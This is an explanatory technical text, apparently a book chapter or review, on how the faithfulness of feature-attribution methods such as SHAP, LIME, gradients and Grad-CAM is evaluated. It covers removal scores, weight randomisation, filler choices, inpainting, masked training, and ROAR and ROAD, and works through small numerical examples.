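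The amount of noise matters when the output is a yes-or-no decision. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 whenever its first feature is above 0 and does not use its second feature. At the input (2, 2), a little noise leaves the first feature above 0, so the output stays at 1 whichever feature is changed, and the right and wrong explanations both have a PGI of 0. More noise gives them different scores, but it also produces inputs that no longer resemble the data. Choosing the right amount in advance would require some idea of the correct explanation.

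### When a metric and a method share a rule

LIME, SHAP and the removal scores all alter inputs and record the model's outputs. If a score alters inputs the same way as one of the methods it evaluates, that method has an advantage.

For infidelity, Yeh and colleagues proved this exactly. They worked out which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity for several choices of I.

| How the score alters the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
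|---|---|
| Replaces all features with filler values at once | Any explanation that satisfies completeness |
| Changes one feature by a tiny amount | Plain gradients |
| Sets one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion (the fall in output when that feature goes) |
| Sets random groups of features to zero, weighted as in SHAP | Shapley values |

When the input was altered in SHAP's own way, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. When square patches were removed from images of handwritten digits instead, SHAP's infidelity was 1.20, compared with 0.46 for an explanation optimised for square patches. A researcher can therefore make almost any of these methods score best by choosing how to alter the input.

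Yeh and colleagues regard this as a strength because it offers a way to design explanations, and one of their experiments supports them. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. They then optimised an explanation for the removal of either half. Sixteen people used explanations to guess which half a model relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the optimised explanation, and between 47% and 53% of the time, about chance, with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

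This shows that infidelity can be very useful to someone who knows which change they care about. In the experiment, the researchers knew that the answer was one half or the other, and removed those halves. People who design a benchmark to rank methods for general use don't know which change will matter, so the alteration they choose partly determines which method ranks first.

Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to the prediction gap. They consider scores that compare a model's outputs near an input with the outputs predicted from an attribution. If the nearby inputs come from random noise and the score uses squared error, the best possible explanation is the one LIME computes, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the nearby inputs instead replace groups of features with their averages, with suitable weights, the best explanation is SHAP. They argue that PGI is the same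 as the LIME case except that it uses absolute error.

PGI resembles LIME, but the resemblance is looser than the exact match that Yeh and colleagues proved for infidelity. PGI uses an attribution only to choose which features receive noise, never to predict an output.

Rawal and colleagues' experimental evidence is more persuasive. They used a known attack that disguises a model that discriminates by race or sex, so that LIME or SHAP ranks a harmless decoy feature as the most important. They then tested whether PGI and PGU scored explanations that highlighted the protected feature better than those that highlighted a decoy. Across ten disguised models, built from one dataset on lending and two on criminal justice, PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. For one lending model designed to fool LIME, PGI scored the decoy higher (0.148) than the feature the model used (0.032). Rawal and colleagues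 were promoting a rival score, and PGI was right more often than not, but an auditor could hardly rely on a check that misses three disguised models in ten.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes the same complaint about the OpenXAI benchmark, where some metrics alter the input and others compare explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression. It reports that LIME and gradients scored better than SHAP in the published results, even though they gave the same importances for every input. Constant importances correctly describe how sensitive a linear model is to each feature, but they are much less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the model refused their loan.

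### Randomising the weights

These scores all measure a change in the model's output. Researchers can also measure how much the explanation changes. For example, Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance. A stable explanation seems more trustworthy, but stability alone is weak evidence, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input and every model has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score.

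The weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues would expose such a method, because it alters the model and checks whether the explanation changes. They compute a saliency map for a trained network, then replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. They continue down one layer at a time until they have randomised every layer. At each stage they measure how similar the new map is to the original. In another version, they randomise only one layer.

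On the small model, the test would replace the weights (2, 1, 0) with random numbers. Plain gradients would then equal the new weights, so they would pass. A method that always gave attribution B, because doctors expect blood glucose to matter, would still give B, so it would fail.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of its attributions by size stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the correlation between the signed maps dropped to about zero. Gradient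 × input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, behaved the same way.

In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing general about digits or clothes, so it did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit, and a person might well have accepted its map as a sensible explanation.

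The comparison with an edge detector suggests why some methods fail. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that slides a 3 × 3 filter over a picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which responses around that pixel are above zero. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Methods that multiply by the input have a simpler problem. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background is zero, so multiplying the picture by random numbers still leaves the shape of the digit.

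### Criticism and revised versions

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that the randomisation test is not sufficient grounds for ranking methods or rejecting them outright, though many researchers have used it that way. They noticed that Guided Backpropagation does badly on the test but clearly beats plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when researchers blur the highlighted regions and measure how the output changes. The same is true of several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer.

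Part of their explanation is that noisy maps score well on the test. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of similarity between maps, depends on how much two maps vary together within each small patch. Two maps of random noise do not vary together, so their similarity is close to zero, which is nearly the best possible score on the test. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the test cannot separate the effects of this noise from those of randomising the weights.

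Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark before and after randomisation, and so stay partly the same. They saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised everything above its twelfth layer. In a ResNet, which has connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores after they randomised a single layer.

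The result also depends on how the maps are prepared. Several of the original comparisons dropped the plus and minus signs, and Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients, which they co-invented, passes if the signs are kept. Binder and colleagues cite other work in which the same method passed or failed depending on the model and the task.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they do not refute the criticism of Guided Backpropagation. Its strong result with blurred regions could arise because blurring the edges of an object probably hurts most image classifiers. A map of edges might therefore do well in such a test even if it contained little information about the particular network.

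*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over noisy copies of the input, usually 50, before measuring similarity. It also randomises the network from the bottom up. On VGG-16, the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, and gradient-based methods fell the most relative to the others.

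Efficient MPRT does not compare maps with each other at all. It measures the complexity of a map by its entropy, which is high when the attributions are spread evenly over many values. The score is the relative increase in complexity once every layer is random:

Efficient MPRT = (complexity after − complexity before) ÷ complexity before

This version is based on the idea that a random network should produce more disordered explanations. It ranks Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original test's ranking. Hedström and colleagues also included attributions made of random numbers, which should always come last, but in some settings these narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. When the researchers measured the reliability of both tests on a scale from 0 to 1, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient version slightly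 higher, between 0.55 and 0.74.

All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested gave explanations that changed to some degree when the weights changed, so in their view all of them pass if the test is only whether an explanation depends on the model. Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation must depend on the model. Faithfulness requires this dependence, but it does not require a large change at every stage, as the example of the lake shows.

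Passing the test is also not enough to show that a method is correct. Pure noise passes, and so can a method that is systematically wrong. For example, a method could compute the correct attribution for the small model, A = (2, 1, 0), and report the scores in reverse order, B = (0, 1, 2). New weights would change its output as much as they change the correct one, so both would get the same score on the test. The test can show that a method's output doesn't depend on the model, but not whether A or B is correct.

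### Steering features inside a language model

Researchers now apply the same logic inside language models, where they often alter the network's internal features instead of the words in the input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP can identify the features that matter.

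Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with an autoencoder that has 32,768 features, and gave it sentences from film reviews. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output. To check the scores, the researchers steered the language model by adding a set amount to one feature at a time and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

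When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another on 116 features, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the effects of steering. The size of a feature's SHAP score had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of its effect. No method had a statistically significant correlation with the direction of the effect, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". So agreement among methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

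Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had caused the change. They scored each method by how often it ranked a feature changed by the edit above an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 when they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, although the language model's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight for SHAP to detect.

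The results for a linear probe make SHAP a less likely cause of the poor match with steering. SHAP's values are exact for this probe, and the other two methods give identical values, but the correlation with steering was only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. The mismatch must therefore have another cause, possibly that the language model does not use the features in the way the probe does. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured the language model because it is the system that people want to understand.

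Another likely source is that they summarised SHAP by averaging each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, the sign of that average depends partly on whether the feature was more active in those sentences than in the comparison set. The probe's raw weights do not have this problem. A weight gives the effect of adding a fixed amount to a feature, and steering also adds a fixed amount. The correlation between the weights and the direction of the steering effects was 0.41.

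## Inputs the model was never trained on

Deletion, insertion and the other removal scores rest on the assumption that the output changes because the model has lost information. But a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond to it erratically. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data a model now receives a distribution shift. If a classifier's confidence in "husky" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after a removal, the score is the same whether the missing pixels held the evidence for a husky or the holes disrupted the network's output.

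The second cause is common. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, give examples in which they deleted or blurred randomly chosen pixels and classifiers changed their predictions, even though most of the picture was still visible. Gomez and colleagues looked for the shift inside a ResNet50. They plotted its internal representations of 100 bird photographs at each stage of deletion and insertion, along with those of 500 unaltered photographs, on a two-dimensional map. When 40% of a picture was masked, its representation was already well away from the unaltered ones. Blurring moved the representations less, probably because a blurred image keeps its coarse shapes and colours. Such maps distort distances, so the plot shows that there is a shift but does not reliably show its size.

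### A filler that hides the difference

The choice of filler value can ruin a score even when the altered inputs are ordinary. In the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3, let x1 again be the code for the clinic that took the sample. Suppose most patients come from clinic 1, so an auditor uses the filler (1, 0, 0), which replaces x1 with its most common value and the other two features with 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), "removing" x1 leaves it at 1, so the model's output does not change.

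| Features removed | Output under A = (2, 1, 0) | Output under B = (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 2 |
| Area under the curve | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both areas are ⅓ × (3 + 2.5 + 2) = 2.5. With a filler of zeros, A scored 0.83 and B scored 2.17, so changing only the filler removed the difference in score between a right and a wrong explanation. The best possible score is now 2.17, and any explanation that ranks x2 first gets it, even though the model gives x1 twice the weight of x2.

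A deletion score evaluates an explanation relative to only one comparison input. Here that input is a typical patient from clinic 1. Compared with that patient, this patient's clinic made no difference, so the score can fairly be defended as correct, but explanation A uses a different comparison input.

Distribution shift does not affect this example, because a linear formula works the same way on every input and (1, 0, 1) could be a real patient's record. Removing distribution shift may therefore not solve the problem of the filler.

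### Eleven fillers compared

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the filler matters for real image classifiers. They used eleven:

- a single colour: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the image itself
- random noise, drawn from either a uniform or a normal distribution
- the image's own pixels, shuffled either across the whole picture or within a small area
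- the image with either the strengths or the alignment of its spatial frequencies scrambled

They scored more than 20,000 explanations, most for a ResNet50 and about 6,000 for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On both networks, the deletion ranking of the explanation methods changed drastically with the choice of filler, so a researcher could promote a particular method by choosing a filler that favored it.

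Insertion gave much steadier rankings on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues think this steadiness is misleading. They measured how far each altered image was, inside the network, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images well outside the training distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images within it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, so it gives better scores to maps that return to images like the training data in a few steps, whichever filler is used. Earlier work had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a fix, but the rankings still depended on the filler.

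Picard and colleagues also tried to prove that the problem arises in linear models. They correctly show that with zero as the filler, methods that rank features by weight times value get the best deletion score. For a linear model, these include Integrated Gradients, RISE and gradient × input. The second proof concerns a filler that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. They conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad then score best, but the last step of the proof reverses an inequality, and the corrected result is more damaging to the deletion score than the original. The noise averages ½, so in the small model it raises the output. Under A, which is the gradient, the average outputs are 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.5. Under B they are 3, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The areas are 4.08 and 3.42, and since lower is better, the wrong explanation gets the better score.

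They considered a filler good if it removed information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. They measured how much information a filler removed by how far the network's raw class scores fell. None of the eleven fillers did well on both counts, and those that removed more information produced images less like the training images. For most of the fillers, the network also confidently assigned a class to images made only of filler. A network may therefore treat a grey square as evidence for a class, even though the square looks empty to a person.

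Picard and colleagues therefore built a filler for each network. They started with an image whose frequencies have the average strengths found in the dataset, then adjusted how the frequencies line up until the activity in the network's next-to-last layer was as close to zero as possible. The resulting images look very different across networks, and they achieve a better compromise than the standard fillers. This is partly by design, since both measurements use the network whose activity the filler was built to minimize. A better compromise also does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is right. Because each network has its own filler, scores for different networks come from slightly different tests.

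### What the model falls back on

A common objection to removal scores is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the altered input was unfamiliar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

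Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that a word was important to a prediction expects to learn how the model has come to treat that word as evidence. The training data largely determine how the model behaves on familiar inputs. On inputs unlike any of the data, the output depends much more on the random numbers that training started from, the order of the examples, the training settings and the model's prior (the tendencies it had before it saw the data). An explanation that relies on such outputs therefore does not convey what its reader thinks it does. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

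One example is BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether single words are positive or negative. The importance of "wonderful" is the model's output for that word minus its output for a special mask symbol. But the symbol never occurs in the sentiment data, so the model cannot have learned from that data what to output for it. Two training runs could therefore produce models that give the same output for every real word but different importance scores.

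The strength of this argument depends on the purpose of the explanation. It is convincing if an auditor wants to know what a model learned to rely on. But an engineer who wants to know how a camera system will cope with a dirty lens has good reason to study how the system responds to missing parts of the image, whatever causes that response.

The size of the problem also depends on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured accuracy. They removed the same words with every technique, so any difference in accuracy came from the technique. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to the removed words. It was up to 10.5 percentage points lower when they set the vectors representing those words to zero. Averaging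 the model's predictions over plausible replacement words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best technique, even though it gives the model natural-looking text.

### Generated replacements

Generative image models can fill a hole with something realistic, a process called inpainting. The metric of Cohen and colleagues uses Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from text, and works as follows:

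1. Find the classifier's first and second choices for the photograph.
2. Erase the 10% of the picture that the explanation ranks highest, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. Have Stable Diffusion fill the gap, with the name of the second choice as its prompt.
4. Run the classifier again. The explanation scores zero unless the second choice is now the first.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the picture, up to 50%.

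A strange image might lead the classifier to predict any class, and with the ordinary removal scores the predictions sometimes became "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain". Requiring one particular, plausible class excludes most of these accidental predictions.

Cohen and colleagues judged each metric by how far it separated real explanation methods from a random choice of pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

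| Way of altering the image | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Inpainting had the widest separation on the three convolutional networks, but no clear advantage on the transformer. On the convolutional networks, the older scores ranked SmoothGrad first, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had scored well because its scattered pixels produced strange images. When the metrics disagreed, 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that inpainting ranked first, but they were choosing the map that best fitted the picture and the label, which tests plausibility.

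The main drawback is that the metric depends on a second model. Stable Diffusion could reliably draw only 661 of the ImageNet classes for the ResNet and VGG tests, so the metric has to leave out photographs whose second-choice class is among the rest. It is also slow. When more than half of the picture is missing, the generator often adds a new object of the second class, and the result is weak evidence about the pixels it replaced. Something similar could happen with smaller gaps when the maps are compact, as Grad-CAM's are, because a compact gap leaves more room for a new object than scattered patches do.

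Another problem is that the metric weights its successes using the explanation method being tested. To check that the new pixels caused the prediction to change, it applies the method to the new image and measures how much of the resulting map falls in the expected places. A method that gave the same map for every image and class would receive full weight whenever the prediction changed.

Picard and colleagues object to inpainting more generally. If a correct explanation of the husky model highlights the snow and that region is removed, a generator that fills the gap to match its surroundings will paint snow again. The evidence stays in the picture, so the correct explanation scores badly. Prompting the generator for another class reduces this risk, but it may still paint the new animal in snow. In another of their examples, a generator reconstructed nearly the same picture with two very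 different masks, so a structured explanation and a random one would receive similar deletion scores.

### Changes too small to see

A tester can make the change tiny instead of making the replacement realistic. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, borrow a technique from adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool a classifier. They compute the gradient of the classifier's error and move every pixel value up or down by 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the error. The change is invisible to a person but usually makes the model's confidence collapse. They then restore the original pixels in the order an explanation ranks them and record how quickly the confidence returns, so a high area under the confidence curve indicates a good explanation.

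This needs no filler because the attack supplies the altered values. In the small model, an attack with steps of 0.1 lowers x1 and x2 to 0.9 and leaves x3 unchanged, which gives an output of 2.7. Restoring the features in A's order gives outputs of 2.7, 2.9, 3 and 3, and restoring them in B's order gives 2.7, 2.7, 2.8 and 3. The areas under the two curves are 2.92 for A and 2.78 for B, so A correctly scores higher.

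Nieradzik and colleagues tested 14 explanation methods and two dummy maps on 15 combinations of dataset and network. One dummy map was the output of an edge detector and the other was random noise. A sound metric should rank the edge detector's map second to last and the noise last. The table shows how many times out of 15 each metric did so.

| Metric | Edge map second to last | Random map last |
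|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 |
| Insertion, starting from black | 4 | 11 |
| Insertion, starting from a blur | 12 | 12 |
| Small perturbations | 15 | 15 |

Random noise even scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion, averaging 0.302 against 0.310 (lower is better). The new metric's rankings were also the most consistent across the 15 combinations, although their average rank correlation was only 0.47, against 0.24 for deletion. As the pixels returned, the network's confidence held steady or rose in 97% of the steps, which suggests that few of the intermediate images disrupted its predictions.

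SmoothGrad came first on all three datasets and plain gradients second, but this result is less impressive because the attack itself follows the gradient. In a linear model, restoring a feature changes the output in proportion to the size of its weight, so the best possible order is the order of the gradients. Yeh and colleagues proved a similar result for infidelity, where plain gradients are the best explanation of a tiny change. The metric from Nieradzik and colleagues is very good at identifying useless maps, but it may rank SmoothGrad and plain gradients above the other real methods because they use the gradient, as the attack does.

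The metric also measures sensitivity, as plain gradients do, rather than contribution, which was the original question. If a patient's x2 were 10, that feature would contribute 10 to the small model's output and x1 only 2, yet restoring x1 first would still score best. The images are also less ordinary than they look. Their pixel values have almost the same distribution as before, but the attack selected the changes because the network handles them badly.

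### Training the model on masked inputs

The repairs so far change the altered input to suit the model. ROAR instead changes the model by retraining it after each removal. A model can also be trained once to handle missing features, before any explanation is scored.

In Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues copy every text in a training batch, remove most of the copy's words at random, keep the same label, and train the model on both versions. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the large differences between removal techniques almost disappeared.

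The explanations' scores also changed. One common score, sufficiency, is the fall in confidence when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a search method called Anchors scored better than LIME on the ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0), but worse on the models trained with missing words (31.0 against 27.1). Scores were often worse on the models trained with missing words. Hase and colleagues think strange inputs make good scores too easy to get, because it is easier to find a set of words that sends confidence to 0 or 1 in an ordinary model than in one trained with missing words.

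In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune an image classifier on ImageNet with one of 16 patches blanked out in half of the training images. They then blank out each patch in turn, record how much the class score falls, and compute the rank correlation between these falls and the total attribution in each patch. Because the patches blanked out in training are chosen at random, their position doesn't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to compare many explanation methods.

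Fine-tuning the model for each filler largely solves the problem of which filler to use, at least for single patches. Rankings with zero as the filler correlated at 0.99 with rankings from random noise and 0.96 with those from a blur. The distribution shift itself mattered only moderately. The same test without fine-tuning gave a ranking that correlated at 0.89 with the new one, although the leaders changed from Grad-CAM and its relatives to a version of Integrated Gradients. The two fixes for distribution shift give conflicting results for SmoothGrad, one of the most popular methods, which ranked first under small perturbations but here worsened every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with.

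Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about seven hours and, more importantly, means that the explanations describe a slightly different model. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Grad-CAM maps were also much more alike before and after fine-tuning than between the two architectures. These results are reassuring for a benchmark but would be less so for an auditor with a doubtful case, since models that are similar on average may still make a particular decision for different reasons. The test also blanks out only one patch at a time, so it cannot detect evidence that the model finds in either of two places. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes another method based on fine-tuning and reports better assessments than earlier metrics on several kinds of data, but leaves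 fine-tuning with little training data to future work.

One way to avoid the mismatch is to train the deployed model on masked inputs as well as intact ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) propose this for RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and, in the other half, mask a random share of the words, from none to all. Performance on intact texts did not fall on any of 16 datasets, but training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

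A statistical test checks whether the masked texts are familiar to the model by comparing its internal activity on each one with its activity on masked validation data. The test often flagged masked texts as unusual after ordinary fine-tuning, but rarely did after masked fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that no shift remains, because the test can fail to detect one.

To score an explanation, Madsen and colleagues mask the top-ranked words, recompute the explanation, mask again, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. On film reviews, the highest score was 56.4, from a method that searches for the masking order that does best on this test. Masking one word at a time and recording the effect scored 51.6, Integrated Gradients 31.8, and gradient × input −3.7, which is worse than random masking. The top two methods had an advantage because they mask words, as the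 test does. But this advantage is easier to defend on this model, because the model has learned to handle masking.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this practice into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the attribution to predict the effect of a change to within a set tolerance ξ:

|actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

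The second requirement, validity, allows only changes that training has prepared the model for. Masking a word is valid only if the model saw masked words in training, and a change to an internal feature must stay within the range of values the feature had in training. Guide Labs, the company behind the work, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, from the start to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it.

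In the small model, A exactly predicts the effect of setting each feature to zero, so it meets the first condition even with a tolerance of zero. B is wrong by 2 for both x1 and x3. Whether A meets the second condition depends on whether the training data included records with features set to zero. If the developers had instead recorded every missing clinic code as 1, then 1 would qualify as the filler for x1 under the definition. The true effect of removing x1 would then be 0, and A would fail because it predicts 2.

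Under this definition, the filler is therefore chosen by whoever trains the model, not by the tester, which at least prevents anyone from choosing it afterwards to favour a particular method. The definition also rules out removal tests on most existing image classifiers, even when an attribution predicts their outputs well, because they were never trained on images with missing patches. An auditor who receives such a model can either test it on these unfamiliar images anyway or fine-tune a copy on them and explain the copy instead.

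## Retraining the model after removal

Researchers can train a new model on the altered data instead of testing an existing model on inputs unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ROAR (Remove and Retrain). If a network is trained on photographs with grey holes, the holes are a normal part of its input. If it is still less accurate than a network trained on intact photographs, the likely reason is that the holes removed information.

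### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier, and use the explanation method to explain its output for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, because training is partly random.
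5. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and plot the accuracy.

The steeper the fall in accuracy, the better the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues included two controls that do not use the model: a random choice of pixels and an edge detector. An explanation method should cause a steeper fall than either.

The experiments used a ResNet-50 to test 18 variants of explanation methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). A companion test kept the pixels ranked most important and deleted the rest. The experiments used 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

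As a control, 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were deleted at random. The original network was right on 0.5% of these photographs. New networks trained on such photographs were right 63.5% of the time, compared with 76.7% when trained on intact ones. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

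Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random deletion, on every dataset and at every deletion level, and no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than random deletion, and averaging 15 noisy maps often gave a worse result than using a single map. Only two variants of SmoothGrad did well, and they beat the controls by a wide margin. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

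Many researchers took this as evidence that popular explanation methods are close to useless. Researchers have since found several reasons why a good method could do worse than random deletion.

### A score for a different model

ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the one that the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels did not matter or the same information remains elsewhere in the image.

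An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how far the original and retrained models can differ. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the most informative features had been removed first. With ROAR, which retrains the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone, and they conclude that ROAR gave the correct result.

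But the original least-squares model was using the 12 uninformative features. Every feature in these data contains some of the same random noise, and the model uses the uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. Deleting them therefore damages that model, while a new model can learn to predict well without them. ROAR identified the features that are informative in the data, whereas the test without retraining identified the features that the original model depended on, which are the ones that matter to an auditor.

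Redundant features cause a related problem. In the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3, suppose clinic 1 treats exactly the patients with high blood glucose, so x1 and x3 are equal for every patient. Under attribution A = (2, 1, 0), x1 is deleted first, but a new model can give x3 the weight of 2 and predict just as well. Under attribution B = (0, 1, 2), x3 is deleted first, and a new model can again predict just as well.

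| Features deleted | Features left under A | Features left under B |
|---|---|---|
| One | x2 and x3 | x1 and x2 |
| Two | x3 | x1 |
| Three | None | None |

At each step the retrained models have the same information under A as under B, so ROAR scores the two attributions equally. Ordinary deletion, which replaces features with zeros, identified the correct one. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many levels of deletion, because accuracy drops sharply once the last of a set of redundant features is gone. That would not help here, since the two curves are identical throughout.

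### Holes that reveal the class

Suppose each image has two pixels, one dark and one white. The left pixel is dark in class 1, and the right pixel is dark in class 2. A correct explanation ranks the dark pixel first, so ROAR replaces it with grey. The grey pixel is now on the left in class 1 and on the right in class 2. A new model can classify every image perfectly from the position of the grey pixel, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

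Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. They call the pattern of deleted pixels the mask, and split the information that an altered image gives about the class into three parts:

Altered image = pixel values + mask − mitigator

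The first part is the information about the class that the altered image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask would add once the altered image has been seen, and it is large when the removed pixels are hard to find. In the example, identifying the class takes one bit of information.

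| Filler value | Pixel values | Mask | Mitigator | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, which is easy to spot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White, which looks like background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Filling removed pixels with white turns every image in both classes into two white pixels, so the retrained model can only guess, and the correct explanation gets the best possible score.

In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. Another network could identify almost without error which pixels had been replaced by the average colour. The leak probably explains part of why real methods do poorly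 compared with random deletion, since randomly chosen pixels carry no information about the class.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), uses noisy linear imputation to fill in the removed pixels so that they are hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of equations that can be solved quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

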